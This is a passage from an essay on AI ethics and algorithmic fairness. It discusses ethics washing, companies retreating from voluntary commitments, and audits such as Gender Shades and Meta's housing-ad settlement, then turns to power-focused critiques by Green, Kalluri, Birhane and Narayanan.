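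Wagner suggests how to distinguish serious ethics from ethics washing. An organisation should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, and explain how it reaches decisions. It should keep a stable list of standards and justify choosing them over others. Its ethics should not replace human rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. A company could meet all of these conditions and still make harmful products, but most lists of principles would not meet them.

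### Retreat from voluntary commitments

Google's principles have since failed Wagner's test of stability. In June 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Greene and colleagues had stopped collecting statements a month earlier, so their sample does not include this pledge, which was the kind of refusal they had found missing.

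In February 2025 Google removed the list. Its executives cited global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments should work together on technology that supports national security. The revised principles still promised testing, privacy protection and efforts to avoid unfair bias, and referred in general terms to international law and human rights. OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, dropping its general ban on military use but keeping a ban on using its services to develop weapons.

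Companies have also cut or dispersed their ethics staff. Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI work. Both companies said their work on responsible AI would continue. Ethicists who work alongside product developers may have more influence than a separate team, but may also find it harder to object to a launch their own manager wants.

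In the United States, political pressure has added to commercial pressure, bearing out Barocas's prediction of resistance. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order in which President Biden had asked federal agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. In July the Trump administration's AI plan called for the federal standards institute to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. At the same time, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, in an executive order that treated diversity programmes as a threat to both.

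These retreats are relevant to the claim that narrow commitments cost companies nothing. Google's weapons pledge was clearly costly, but it was a broad commitment that ruled out whole categories of business. In 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. When Google revised its principles, it dropped the promise that limited what it could sell and kept the promises that engineers can work on, as the critics would have predicted.

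The cuts to ethics teams are harder to interpret. These teams cost money, and their objections can delay products. But a company cutting 10,000 jobs will also cut teams that caused it little trouble.

Government hostility further complicates the argument. If officials treat fairness as an ideology, a company may lose contracts by publicly committing to it, even though bias tests are cheap to run. If the company then deleted the word "fairness" from its website, that would not show that bias testing had been a burden. Whether it still ran the tests and acted on the results would be better evidence.

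The Trump administration's hostility to the doctrine of disparate impact counts against the view that fairness work never threatens anyone powerful. The administration would have little reason to attack a doctrine that did not constrain employers and lenders. A critic can believe that fairness metrics leave structural injustice in place and still have good reason to defend the laws that use them.

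These changes seem to strengthen the complaint that voluntary principles are a poor substitute for law. Google needed nobody's permission to drop a pledge it had kept for more than six years, but an employer covered by Local Law 144 cannot exempt itself from publishing a bias audit, even though New York has enforced the law weakly.

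## The case for narrow technical work

Defenders of technical work can accept that a system may pass every test and still leave an injustice in place. They need to show that work on narrower problems does enough good to be worth doing, and that it doesn't get in the way of something better. Some defenders are also critics. Rediet Abebe, who wrote with Kasy about the limits of fairness metrics, and Solon Barocas, who warned of affirmative action in disguise, wrote one of the most careful defences with four other scholars.

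### Four roles for computing

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) argues that technology cannot solve injustice by itself, but that computer scientists can help people who want larger changes. One way they can help is by diagnosing problems. In 2013, for example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for first names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up adverts about arrest records. People can learn from that result without agreeing on a remedy. However, a measure risks becoming a target. Some practitioners, for example, now enforce the four-fifths rule strictly and overlook other kinds of bias.

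Computer scientists can also formalise a problem by stating exactly what a system should aim for. At an American bail hearing, the relevant risks are that the defendant will flee or violently harm someone. Some risk tools instead predict any missed court date, and people often miss court because they have no transport or mistake the time. Once the goal is in writing, a defence lawyer can point out this mismatch, which is harder to do with a judge's unspoken hunch.

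Exact goals also expose choices that a vague policy hides. Suppose a charity has one grant for preventing evictions, which would cut one family's risk from 80 to 70 per cent or another's from 40 to 10 per cent. If the charity wants the fewest evictions, it should help the second family, because the expected number would be 0.9 rather than 1.1. If it wants to protect whoever is in most danger, it should help the first. Abebe and a different group of co-authors found that two such goals could rank households for subsidies in exactly opposite orders. But designers who formalise goals may choose ones for which they already have data, and a formula for judging claimants can distract people from judging the policy itself.

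Technical experts can sometimes show that a plan will not work, a role that Abebe and colleagues call rebuttal. In 2017 the US immigration enforcement agency wanted software to predict whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of experts wrote that no computational method could do this reliably, and the agency dropped the plan the next year. Chouldechova's result about error rates is a mathematical rebuttal that covers a whole class of risk scores rather than one product. But rebuttals can backfire. In 2009 the sociologist Kevin Haggerty complained that opponents of CCTV who said it did not work were encouraging the development of more effective cameras.

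The last role is synecdoche, named after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018) is about software for welfare, housing and child protection, but its main concern is American poverty policy. Abebe and colleagues think many of its readers would not have picked up a book about poverty policy alone. The risk is that people blame the software. When a Finnish start-up had prisoners label data, most of the coverage came from the technology press, although exploitative labour is much older than AI.

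These examples show that technical work can serve larger reforms, but Abebe and colleagues chose them to illustrate this and did not estimate how often it happens. Much everyday fairness work, such as adjusting a lender's model until it passes a test, plays none of the four roles, so it has to be justified by what the repair itself achieves.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Existing test sets revealed little about women with darker skin, who made up only 4.4 per cent of one set. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin on a six-point scale. Women with darker skin made up 21.3 per cent of the new set.

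"Gender Shades" tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii classified gender in photographs of faces. The highest error rate was 0.8 per cent for men with lighter skin and 34.7 per cent for women with darker skin. The people in the photographs faced the camera in steady light, so the products would probably have done worse with pictures of a crowd.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test with the versions available in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM had improved the least and still misclassified about 17 per cent of these women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5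 per cent for the same group.

Amazon's rate was close to the worst among the named companies before they were named, which suggests that publicity led to improvements that ordinary product development had not. But this was not a controlled comparison, because the first round did not include Amazon or Kairos, and the three named companies knew what kind of faces the auditors would use. The improvement may also have been narrow, since companies may fix only what they expect someone to check. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest disparities in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them.

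A critic can point out that the companies acted only after pressure from outsiders and bad publicity, though one of the two original auditors, Gebru, was working at Microsoft Research. The repaired products still sorted everyone into two sexes, and customers could use them for the same purposes as before. In Hassein's view, greater accuracy could make matters worse.

But Buolamwini and Gebru also noted that American police were more likely to run face searches on African Americans, and wanted checks on how police used the software as well as on how well it worked. Abebe and colleagues report that further research and advocacy after the audit led some governments to limit or ban face recognition. The error rates were useful both to people who wanted to improve the technology and to those who opposed it altogether, so the audit is a counterexample to the claim that technical work is a distraction.

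### Changing what a health algorithm predicts

A narrow study of an American hospital algorithm that used medical costs as a measure of illness also measured the structural problem. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019) compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' medical records. At the score where the hospital automatically identified people for extra care, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. Care for Black patients also cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions.

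Ratti adds in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that the developers had in effect assumed everyone had the insurance, income and nearby clinics needed to get care.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 27 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The 46 per cent that people often quote comes instead from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

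The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Both tests used past records, so they don't show how many patients later received better care.

The manufacturer cooperated once the researchers approached it, perhaps because changing the target cost it little. Still, the researchers found the problem only because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' records, which outsiders rarely get. Regulators in New York also wrote to the manufacturer's parent company as soon as the study appeared.

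The repair left the number of places in the programme unchanged, so each sicker Black patient who gained a place would take one from a healthier patient. That is fairer, but it does not close the gap in spending. Abebe and colleagues make the same point about housing for homeless people, where a better allocation system can make good use of the existing beds but there are still too few. A defender of narrow technical work can reply that the audit measured the gap in spending, and that this figure is useful to anyone arguing for more clinics.

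### Facebook's housing adverts

Getting Facebook to change how it delivered adverts took much more pressure. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the company let advertisers exclude people by race. Facebook settled with a housing group in 2019 and changed its tools, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found one of the replacements was still biased. The federal housing department also investigated and brought a charge.

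In June 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it had sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and reached a settlement. It alleged, among other things, that Meta's algorithms used race and sex to help decide who in an advertiser's chosen audience saw a housing advert. Meta denied any wrongdoing, according to the agreement (US Justice Department, 2022). It agreed to drop the biased tool, build a new delivery system and pay $115,054, which was the maximum penalty under the law and about equal to Meta's revenue every half-minute that year.

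The result was the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it, and measures the difference as

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the share of impressions each group should receive and the share it does receive, where impressions are the number of times Meta shows an advert. If men and women should each receive half of the impressions, but men receive 40 per cent and women 60 per cent, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 per cent. Meta runs an auction each time it has space for an advert. When a group is seeing too little of a housing advert, the system raises the advertiser's bid for people likely to belong to that group, or lowers it for others. Among adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance within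 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of adverts when measured by sex, and for 81 per cent when measured by estimated race. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that a court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

Meta's own paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reported significant improvements in simulations and live tests. Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside the company. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing to turn the system on. In all 18 tests for race, the racial variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. Differences by sex were mostly small even without the system.

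This is good evidence that the system has some effect, but Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated those figures by averaging the results of the adverts that used the system. The test is therefore stronger evidence that very different adverts reached a similar mix of people than that this mix matched the eligible audience.

The system also meant that adverts reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 per cent more. In four of six tests with the hair advert, both groups being compared saw less of it. When Imana and colleagues instead divided the same $20 budget equally between four groups defined by race and sex, the adverts usually reached more people in every group. The higher cost therefore resulted from Meta's design. The settlement stops Meta from letting housing advertisers target people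 by race or sex, so they could not divide their budgets this way themselves, but Meta could do it for them.

The settlement has loopholes too. Showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero. The targets also count every advert above the minimum size equally. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19 per cent received 79 per cent of the impressions, so a company could leave out most of what people see and still meet the target for race. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this, but the outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, works from totals that Meta supplies and could not easily detect it.

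Other advertisers need remedies that Meta's system cannot provide. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency whose Google adverts for business support went disproportionately to men. They divided the budget by sex but reserved part of it for people whose sex Google had not inferred, since that group may include more people who are poor or non-binary. This reduced the imbalance and cost less than more detailed targeting.

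A critic will note that Meta acted only after pressure from journalists, researchers, campaigners, two government departments and a court. Meta still decides who sees which advert, and it passed the cost of fairness on to advertisers. Fairer advertising also doesn't lower rents, so Sandy, in Young's story, might just see more flats that she could not afford.

Even so, the case shows why measurable requirements are useful to a court, since a judge could enforce a limit of 10 per cent but could not have ordered Meta to make housing just. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent without the system. The comparison used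 only one advert, but it suggests that the legal target mattered at least as much as the technology.

### Ratti's three kinds of AI ethics

Ratti thinks some critics blame one kind of AI ethics for failing to do the work of another. "Ethics and AI" means judging what a system does, and what it is for, by existing standards such as human rights. Most guidelines are of this kind. "Ethics in AI" means engineering a moral commitment into a system, as with differential privacy or a fairness metric. "Ethics of AI" means studying how systems and the practices around them, such as medicine or education, change each other. Ratti puts the hospital algorithm in this last group because nobody could have found the fault by examining the software apart from its setting.

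Justifying ethical principles and building tools to apply them need different skills. A philosopher can argue that people have a right to an explanation without knowing how to program one, and an engineer can build a fairness metric without having worked out why fairness matters. Ratti applies this distinction to Luke Munn's 2023 argument that AI principles are too vague to guide anyone. Ratti thinks Munn expects principles to act as rules, when they are more like the principles in a constitution, which people weigh and then turn into detailed standards for particular cases.

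The argument is a fair reply to the complaint that a particular piece of work is narrow. It would be unreasonable to blame the inventors of differential privacy for high deposits, or to dismiss Gender Shades because it did not redesign policing. The argument is also a fair reply to critics who expect a list of principles to contain engineering instructions. But courts enforce a constitution and do not enforce most AI guidelines, so the argument does not address Munn's further complaint that nothing happens to those who ignore the principles.

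Ratti's classification also has little bearing on the balance between the three kinds. A surgeon isn't to blame for failing to clean up a city's water, but a health service that hired only surgeons would have a problem. Structural critics who say that companies fund mostly "ethics in AI" are objecting to a similar imbalance, and they can accept that each engineer is doing a proper job. The classification may help them, because it gives them names for the work they think is missing.

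### Whether repairs delay reform

Many critics go further and say that small repairs make larger reforms less likely. If they are right, the hospital's new target or Meta's delivery system could do serious harm as well as good. The claim has logical, historical and causal versions, and each needs different support.

Technical repair and structural reform are usually logically compatible, although one version of the critique holds that choosing the repair rules out the reform. A university can make its admissions offers fairer while the city improves its schools, and a hospital group can retrain an algorithm and open a clinic. The two come closest to conflicting when the reform is to abolish the system, since a police force cannot both use better face recognition and stop using it. Even then, a city could ban the software a year after its supplier improved it.

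The historical version of the critique is that, in particular cases, people used an earlier repair to resist a larger change. The record is mixed. The Metropolitan Police cited fairness and accuracy while expanding their use of cameras, and Microsoft lobbied for bias tests when some cities were banning face recognition. But limits on face recognition followed Gender Shades, and Facebook's inadequate repair of 2019 did not prevent the stronger settlement of 2022. Eubanks criticised Los Angeles's system for ranking homeless people for scarce housing for rationing a basic need. According to Abebe and colleagues, the city's homelessness strategy of January 2016 benefited from that system, and increased funding for low-income housing and homelessness services followed. None of these cases shows what would have happened without the repair.

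The causal version of the critique holds that technical repairs delay structural reform, and Narayanan is right that this is hard to test. A repair could weaken reform by reassuring the public or using up money. It could also help by producing evidence and giving campaigners an early success. Delay seems more likely when reformers want to remove a system than when they want to add something to it. A more accurate camera is easier for police to defend, whereas a better health algorithm doesn't obviously weaken the case for clinics.

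Researchers could start with a survey experiment. They would tell all participants that police face recognition makes more mistakes with Black people, tell a random half that the supplier has since fixed this, and ask everyone whether they support banning the technology. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether hearing about the fix changes opinion, but not whether it affects legislation.

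A better study would use a technical fix that is introduced gradually. Suppose a supplier has a retrained health algorithm for 200 hospitals but can install it in only 100 of them during the first two years. If it chose those 100 by lottery, researchers could count how many hospitals in each group opened a clinic or paid for transport in an area with poor access to care. If 30 per cent of the hospitals still waiting did so, but only 15 per cent of those with the new algorithm, that would be fairly good evidence that the fix delayed structural reform. A difference between 30 and 25 per cent could easily arise by chance in a study of this size. The study also could not measure any effect on national legislation, because that would apply to both groups.

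Without such evidence, anyone who wants to withhold a repair for the sake of a later reform has to consider who would be harmed by the delay. In the hospital case it would be Black patients who are ill now, and few structural critics ask for the repair to be withheld. Kasirzadeh and Kasy both accept a role for work on bias. Hassein does reject a repair, but for a reason that doesn't depend on any prediction about reform.

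## Methods that ask who holds power over a system

The hospital algorithm and Meta's adverts improved because someone found a measurable fault and the owner corrected it. Some critics want researchers to start earlier, by asking who controls a system and what it lets them do to other people. These critics still expect people to study and build AI, and several of them rely on statistics.

### From a slogan to questions

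In 2020 Pratyusha Kalluri, a computer scientist at Stanford, published an article in *Nature* called *Don't Ask If Artificial Intelligence Is Good or Fair, Ask How It Shifts Power*. According to a summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*, Kalluri argued that AI tends to take control away from the people whose data it uses, and that researchers who think their field is neutral will fail to notice this. Kalluri wanted researchers to expose systems that concentrate power and to build new ones with the communities they affect.

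"How does it shift power?" is easier to answer when divided into questions that someone could settle with documents and interviews: who sets the system's goal, who can refuse to deal with it, who can appeal against its decisions, and who profits. Suppose a New York employer screens applicants with a video-interview tool that falls under Local Law 144. The employer and the vendor choose what the score predicts. Applicants can rarely insist on a different selection process, and they would have to complain to the city or sue to challenge a rejection. The vendor earns fees, and the employer saves on interviewers. All of this could be true even if the tool had an impact ratio of 1. Kasy and Abebe's measure of power would not capture most of it either, because it covers only who benefits.

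Kalluri has since studied whom a whole research field serves. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, 2023) examined more than 40,000 computer vision papers and patents from three decades. Most of the annotated documents described technology for extracting data about people, usually about their bodies. The number of papers that later fed into surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and much of the research came from elite universities and big technology companies. A patent doesn't prove that anyone built the invention, and software that finds bodies in a picture can also help a car avoid pedestrians. But the study does show how often the research feeds into surveillance patents, which a paper's accuracy figures don't show.

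### Green's three steps

The most detailed method comes from Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, begins with the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. Green argues that this conflict is troubling only under two conditions. A disadvantaged group must be more likely to have the trait that counts against people, such as a high risk of rearrest, and the decision must punish people for having it. Anyone who studies only the moment of decision has to accept both conditions and can merely choose a metric. Green calls that approach "formal algorithmic fairness" and proposes a "substantive" one:

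1. Diagnose the inequality. Does the disparity in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and does the decision make that hierarchy worse? If the answer to both questions is no, an ordinary fairness metric will do.
2. Look for reforms before and after the decision. A "relational" reform reduces the disparity before people reach the decision. A "structural" reform reduces what they lose if it goes against them.
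3. Ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms. Sometimes it could not.

Green applies the steps to pretrial detention. In the first step, Green attributes Black defendants' higher rearrest rate to past and present discrimination, which has left many Black Americans in conditions that encourage crime. Jail adds to the harm by making people more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work afterwards.

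For the second step, relational reforms include better access to education, welfare and affordable housing. Research has linked all three to less crime. Structural reforms include ending detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, which several places have done without an increase in reoffending. Courts could also offer high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. Green turns to software only in the third step. Several states already use algorithms to speed up the clearing of old criminal records, and a risk score could help direct support to those who need it.

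Such reforms would partly ease the conflict in the COMPAS case. At Broward County's rearrest rates, a score with predictive parity and equal miss rates must wrongly flag Black defendants about 1.6 times as often as white ones. If better housing and schools cut the Black rearrest rate from 52 to 45 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 1.2. If a flag led to help instead of jail, the ratio would stay at 1.6, but wrongly flagged people would lose little.

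The conflict would return in another form if there were not enough help for everyone. The people who lost out would then be those the score missed. COMPAS missed nearly half of the white defendants whom police later rearrested but only a little over a quarter of the Black ones, so white defendants would be the ones with grounds to complain about error rates. Missing out on support is much less serious than going to jail, which is Green's main point, but the mathematical conflict would remain.

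The method suits a government better than a software company, because a county might fund both the courts and housing, while a company that sells risk scores controls neither. The method also gives little guidance to a judge who must decide about a defendant that day. Green accepts that many reforms will take time and borrows a way of choosing among them from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Reformers list the changes they would like, keep those that would probably work, and then look for ones that could win enough support.

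The first step is the most open to dispute. Green admits that people who favour ordinary metrics tend to answer no to both questions, even about pretrial detention. Green would therefore give disadvantaged communities a significant say in the answers, since they are usually better placed to recognise a hierarchy. This is reasonable, but a sceptic will object that choosing who answers the questions largely decides the result.

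### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, want designers to use algorithms to make up for past injustice. They accuse fairness researchers of "algorithmic idealism", the assumption that society would reward merit if people were less biased and statistics more accurate. They would distribute resources according to need instead of treating everyone equally. In law, reparation usually requires an identifiable wrongdoer and victim, but Davis and colleagues use the word more broadly because much of the harm they have in mind spreads through institutions and habits.

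The main example in *Algorithmic Reparation* is the recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon left applicants' sex out of the data, but the tool learned from ten years of records in which most employees were men. It marked down applicants who had attended women's colleges or joined women's organisations, and it kept finding new proxies for sex when Amazon tried to correct it. *Algorithmic Reparation* argues that designers should deliberately use bias to produce a more equitable result, and should sometimes abandon a system altogether. A team taking this approach at Amazon would presumably have kept the information about sex, checked how the tool treated people with more than one disadvantage, such as Black women, and adjusted it in their favour.

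New York's audits already report results for combinations of race and sex, so the adjustment is the more radical part, and it is legally risky. Green notes that American law would often forbid a court from setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, and an employer who openly favoured some applicants by race or sex could face a similar legal challenge.

Scholars also disagree about what reparation means. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, makes this point about housing, where the meaning chosen affects whom a lender should help. A bank would need records of past lending to compensate families whom lenders once turned away because of their race. If its aim were to build a fairer city, it might look only at present need, and so help many people whom no bank had wronged. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, still want repair and redress to replace fairness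 as the basis of algorithmic ethics.

### Relational and power-aware ethics

Abeba Birhane, who led the survey of conference papers, would start with the people a system is most likely to harm. *Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane, 2021) objects to treating complicated, changing social problems as mathematical ones. An earlier version, *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019), calls the alternative relational ethics and puts vulnerable groups at its centre. *Five views on the foundations of data science* argues that data scientists who "fix" bias assume there is one correct answer, but that ignoring, removing and reproducing bias are all choices that depend on values. Birhane doesn't think data scientists should make those choices alone.

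In the tenant survey, a team that followed Birhane would talk to tenants before writing any questions. It might learn that many pay late because their wages arrive after the rent is due. A later due date could then help them more than any privacy guarantee. But tenants who pay on time might want landlords to see individual records, while those who pay late would want theirs hidden. Consulting both groups doesn't settle whose interest should come first.

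*Against Relationality*, St Johns's reply to Birhane, describes Birhane's target as a western rationalist position falsely presented as neutral. Someone could agree that no method is neutral and still want numbers. The tenants, for example, would have a stronger case for a new rent day if they could show how many of them received their wages too late to pay rent on time.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff wants developers to examine their own assumptions. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) suggests asking who benefits from a technology, who gains power and who is exploited, who is heard, and which business model is behind it. He wants people to trace how the usual way of thinking about a system came to seem natural, and whose interests that served, before they say what is wrong with the system and what the state should do about it. A hiring company's staff might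 begin by asking how employers came to see hiring as a prediction problem, and who made money from the idea. Mühlhoff thinks a company cannot pay an outside philosopher to do this, because the aim is to change how its own staff think.

In the manifesto, Mühlhoff judges the truth of a history by its effect on people, not by how accurately it records events. This is a weakness because it would make it hard for anyone to show that a history was mistaken. Critics of hiring software have a stronger argument when they point out that vendors have not shown that their scores predict job performance, since a vendor could answer with evidence.

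Mühlhoff also says that ethicists should worry about aligning the companies that build AI with human values, rather than the systems themselves. That seems hasty. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also treats alignment as a matter of governance, but identifies three ways it can fail. Developers may specify the wrong goal, people may be unable to see what the system is doing, or the system may serve some people at others' expense. Any one of these can occur without the others. Regulating companies could help with all three, but a well-regulated company would still need engineers to specify goals and check what its systems were doing.

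### Ten employers and one model

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) look at power across a whole job market. They build on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places through which people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around, and legitimate if there is a good reason for it. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck is a problem even when it is legitimate. They call for "algorithmic pluralism", in which no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity.

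Suppose ten employers each interview half of their applicants, and the same people apply to all ten. If the employers decide independently, an applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance (½ to the tenth power) of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, they reject the same people, so half of the applicants get no interviews. The table shows some cases in between for two groups of 1,024 applicants each, assuming that different models make unrelated decisions.

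| How the employers decide | Applicants in each group rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 |
| Five share a model, five decide independently | 16 |
| Five share one model, five share another | 256 |
| All ten share a model | 512 |

In every row, each employer can select half of each group and publish an impact ratio of 1, and the average applicant gets five interviews. But with one shared model, half of the applicants get ten interviews and the rest get none, which an auditor who looked at one employer at a time would not see.

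The first row is too optimistic about hiring without algorithms, because human recruiters also tend to like the same people. Suppose every employer decides separately, but half of the applicants have an 80 per cent chance of rejection each time and the others have a 20 per cent chance. Each employer still rejects half of the applicants on average, but about 5 per cent of applicants, or 55 out of 1,024, are now rejected everywhere. The damage done by a shared model is therefore the difference between its results and those of the hiring process it replaced, which may be much smaller than the difference between 1 and 512.

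Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same résumé-screening service. This makes it realistic to worry that some people are rejected everywhere, but clients may use different settings, so the figure doesn't show how many are. No single employer can find out, because it can't see its competitors' decisions. One employer might see little harm in rejecting people with career gaps, but if all employers did so, someone who had stopped work to look after a child could be shut out of the job market.

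Jain and colleagues want the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, to collect data on who is rejected across a sector. Competition regulators could step in where direct rivals use the same algorithm. Employers could use different criteria, such as favouring local people, or choose at random among applicants the model cannot confidently rank. Employers have their own reason to do this, because ten companies that want the same people cannot all hire them.

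There are good reasons to reject some people everywhere, since patients are safer if every hospital turns down an incompetent surgeon. Jain and colleagues could reply that the surgeon should still have a way into other careers. They value variety among algorithms only as a way to give different kinds of people a chance. They imagine a society with a single algorithm that rewards 99 per cent of people and excludes a different 1 per cent each year, and they count it as pluralistic in the sense that matters. Their proposal would spread opportunities more widely but would not create more of them. Every row of the table has 5,120 interviews for each group.

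### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan proposes studying the whole organisation that makes a decision, which he calls an algorithmic bureaucracy. He describes three levels. People at the first set goals, those at the second turn the goals into policies, and those at the third apply the policies to individual cases and hear appeals. Most research on fairness concerns the second level, where the model is.

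Officials rarely state their goals in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover their values by comparing actual policies. They might not be able to say how much security they would give up for freedom, but they can say which of two bail laws they prefer. Developers, however, need a stated goal before they can train a machine-learning model, so the choice may fall to whoever is most persistent, or to engineers who pick what is easiest to code. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where algorithms have favoured getting the most benefit from each organ over other moral considerations, apparently with little public debate. He suggests setting goals while building and testing a model, so that people can see what each choice would mean for patients.

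For policies, Narayanan wants researchers to compare a better model with other uses of the same money. Suppose a city has £100,000 for grants of £1,000. Without a model, it makes 100 grants, and 75 go to families in serious need. A model that costs £20,000 leaves money for 80 grants, and 72 go to families in serious need. The model is more accurate, but the city would help three more of these families without it. Research by Juan Carlos Perdomo found that, under certain conditions, widening access does more good than improving predictions.

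Narayanan defends human discretion in individual cases. Viana Ferguson, a former Facebook moderator, reviewed a photograph whose caption implied that a white family's Black child was a pet. She thought it plainly racist but could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. But discretion doesn't always help. In one study of judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations, only 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

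People also need a way to appeal. Officials in several countries have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often using flawed data and giving them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan hopes that software will eventually be able to explain decisions, correct errors in a person's record and pass unusual cases to a human, though in 2025 he thought this was some way off. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a clear explanation is of limited use to an applicant unless someone has the authority to reverse the decision.

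### Whether the methods work

Critics complain that AI ethics guidelines rarely change what organisations do, so it is fair to ask whether the critics' own methods do. Green, Jain and colleagues, and Narayanan support their proposals with arguments and examples of other people's work. None of them reports a trial that measured the result of an organisation adopting the method. By that standard, the narrow work in Gender Shades and the hospital study has better evidence.

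Some of the reforms that proponents of these methods recommend have a track record. Several places have reduced pretrial detention without an increase in reoffending, and statistical analysis has supported campaigns against police stop-and-frisk searches. These examples show that such reforms can work, but not that Green's three steps help anyone find them. Kalluri's question has at least guided a large study of computer vision, although mapping the field's links to surveillance does not change who controls the technology.

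The best evidence for these methods would be decisions that changed because someone used one. A county might drop a risk score after completing Green's first step, or a landlord might change the rent due date after a company consulted tenants. Researchers could also count how many people refused an automated decision and got a human one, and how many appeals succeeded. Those figures would be easier to collect than evidence about power in general.

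### When a shift of power does harm

A change in who holds power isn't always an improvement. Residents who gain control of planning may use it to keep poorer people out of their neighbourhood. When Kentucky gave judges a risk score but left them free to decide how to use it, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Kalluri's question therefore needs a standard for judging the answer. Green supplies part of one, which is that some people may have authority over others if those others can take part in decisions and hold the people in charge to account. A team could use this to object to the residents' control of planning, because their decisions affect people who have no vote in the area.

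People will still disagree about what counts as an injustice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on those measures because of discrimination elsewhere. Some people would call the algorithm biased, and others would say it accurately predicts who will repay. The paper argues against imposing an egalitarian account of bias on those who reject it.

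Narayanan thinks disputes about fairness belong in democratic politics. He gives the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which in 2016 white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to have in their neighbourhoods. Scholars can produce a fairness definition to support almost any view of how much Amazon should do about this, but the public has to accept the answer. This is a problem for critics who want both more democratic control and more equality. Many American voters oppose redistribution, so if the public gets more say over an algorithm, it may choose the less equal option.

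### Whether companies could absorb the new questions

Companies turned fairness into audits they could advertise, and they could do the same with power. A vendor might publish its own "power assessment", or consult a panel of residents who have no authority to stop anything. Mühlhoff expects this, and warns that academics who write guidelines and toolboxes for companies usually contribute to ethics washing. Green describes the three steps as questions to reason about, "rather than a mandatory checklist". That makes them harder to reduce to box-ticking, but also easier to ignore, because nobody can say that a company has failed to comply.

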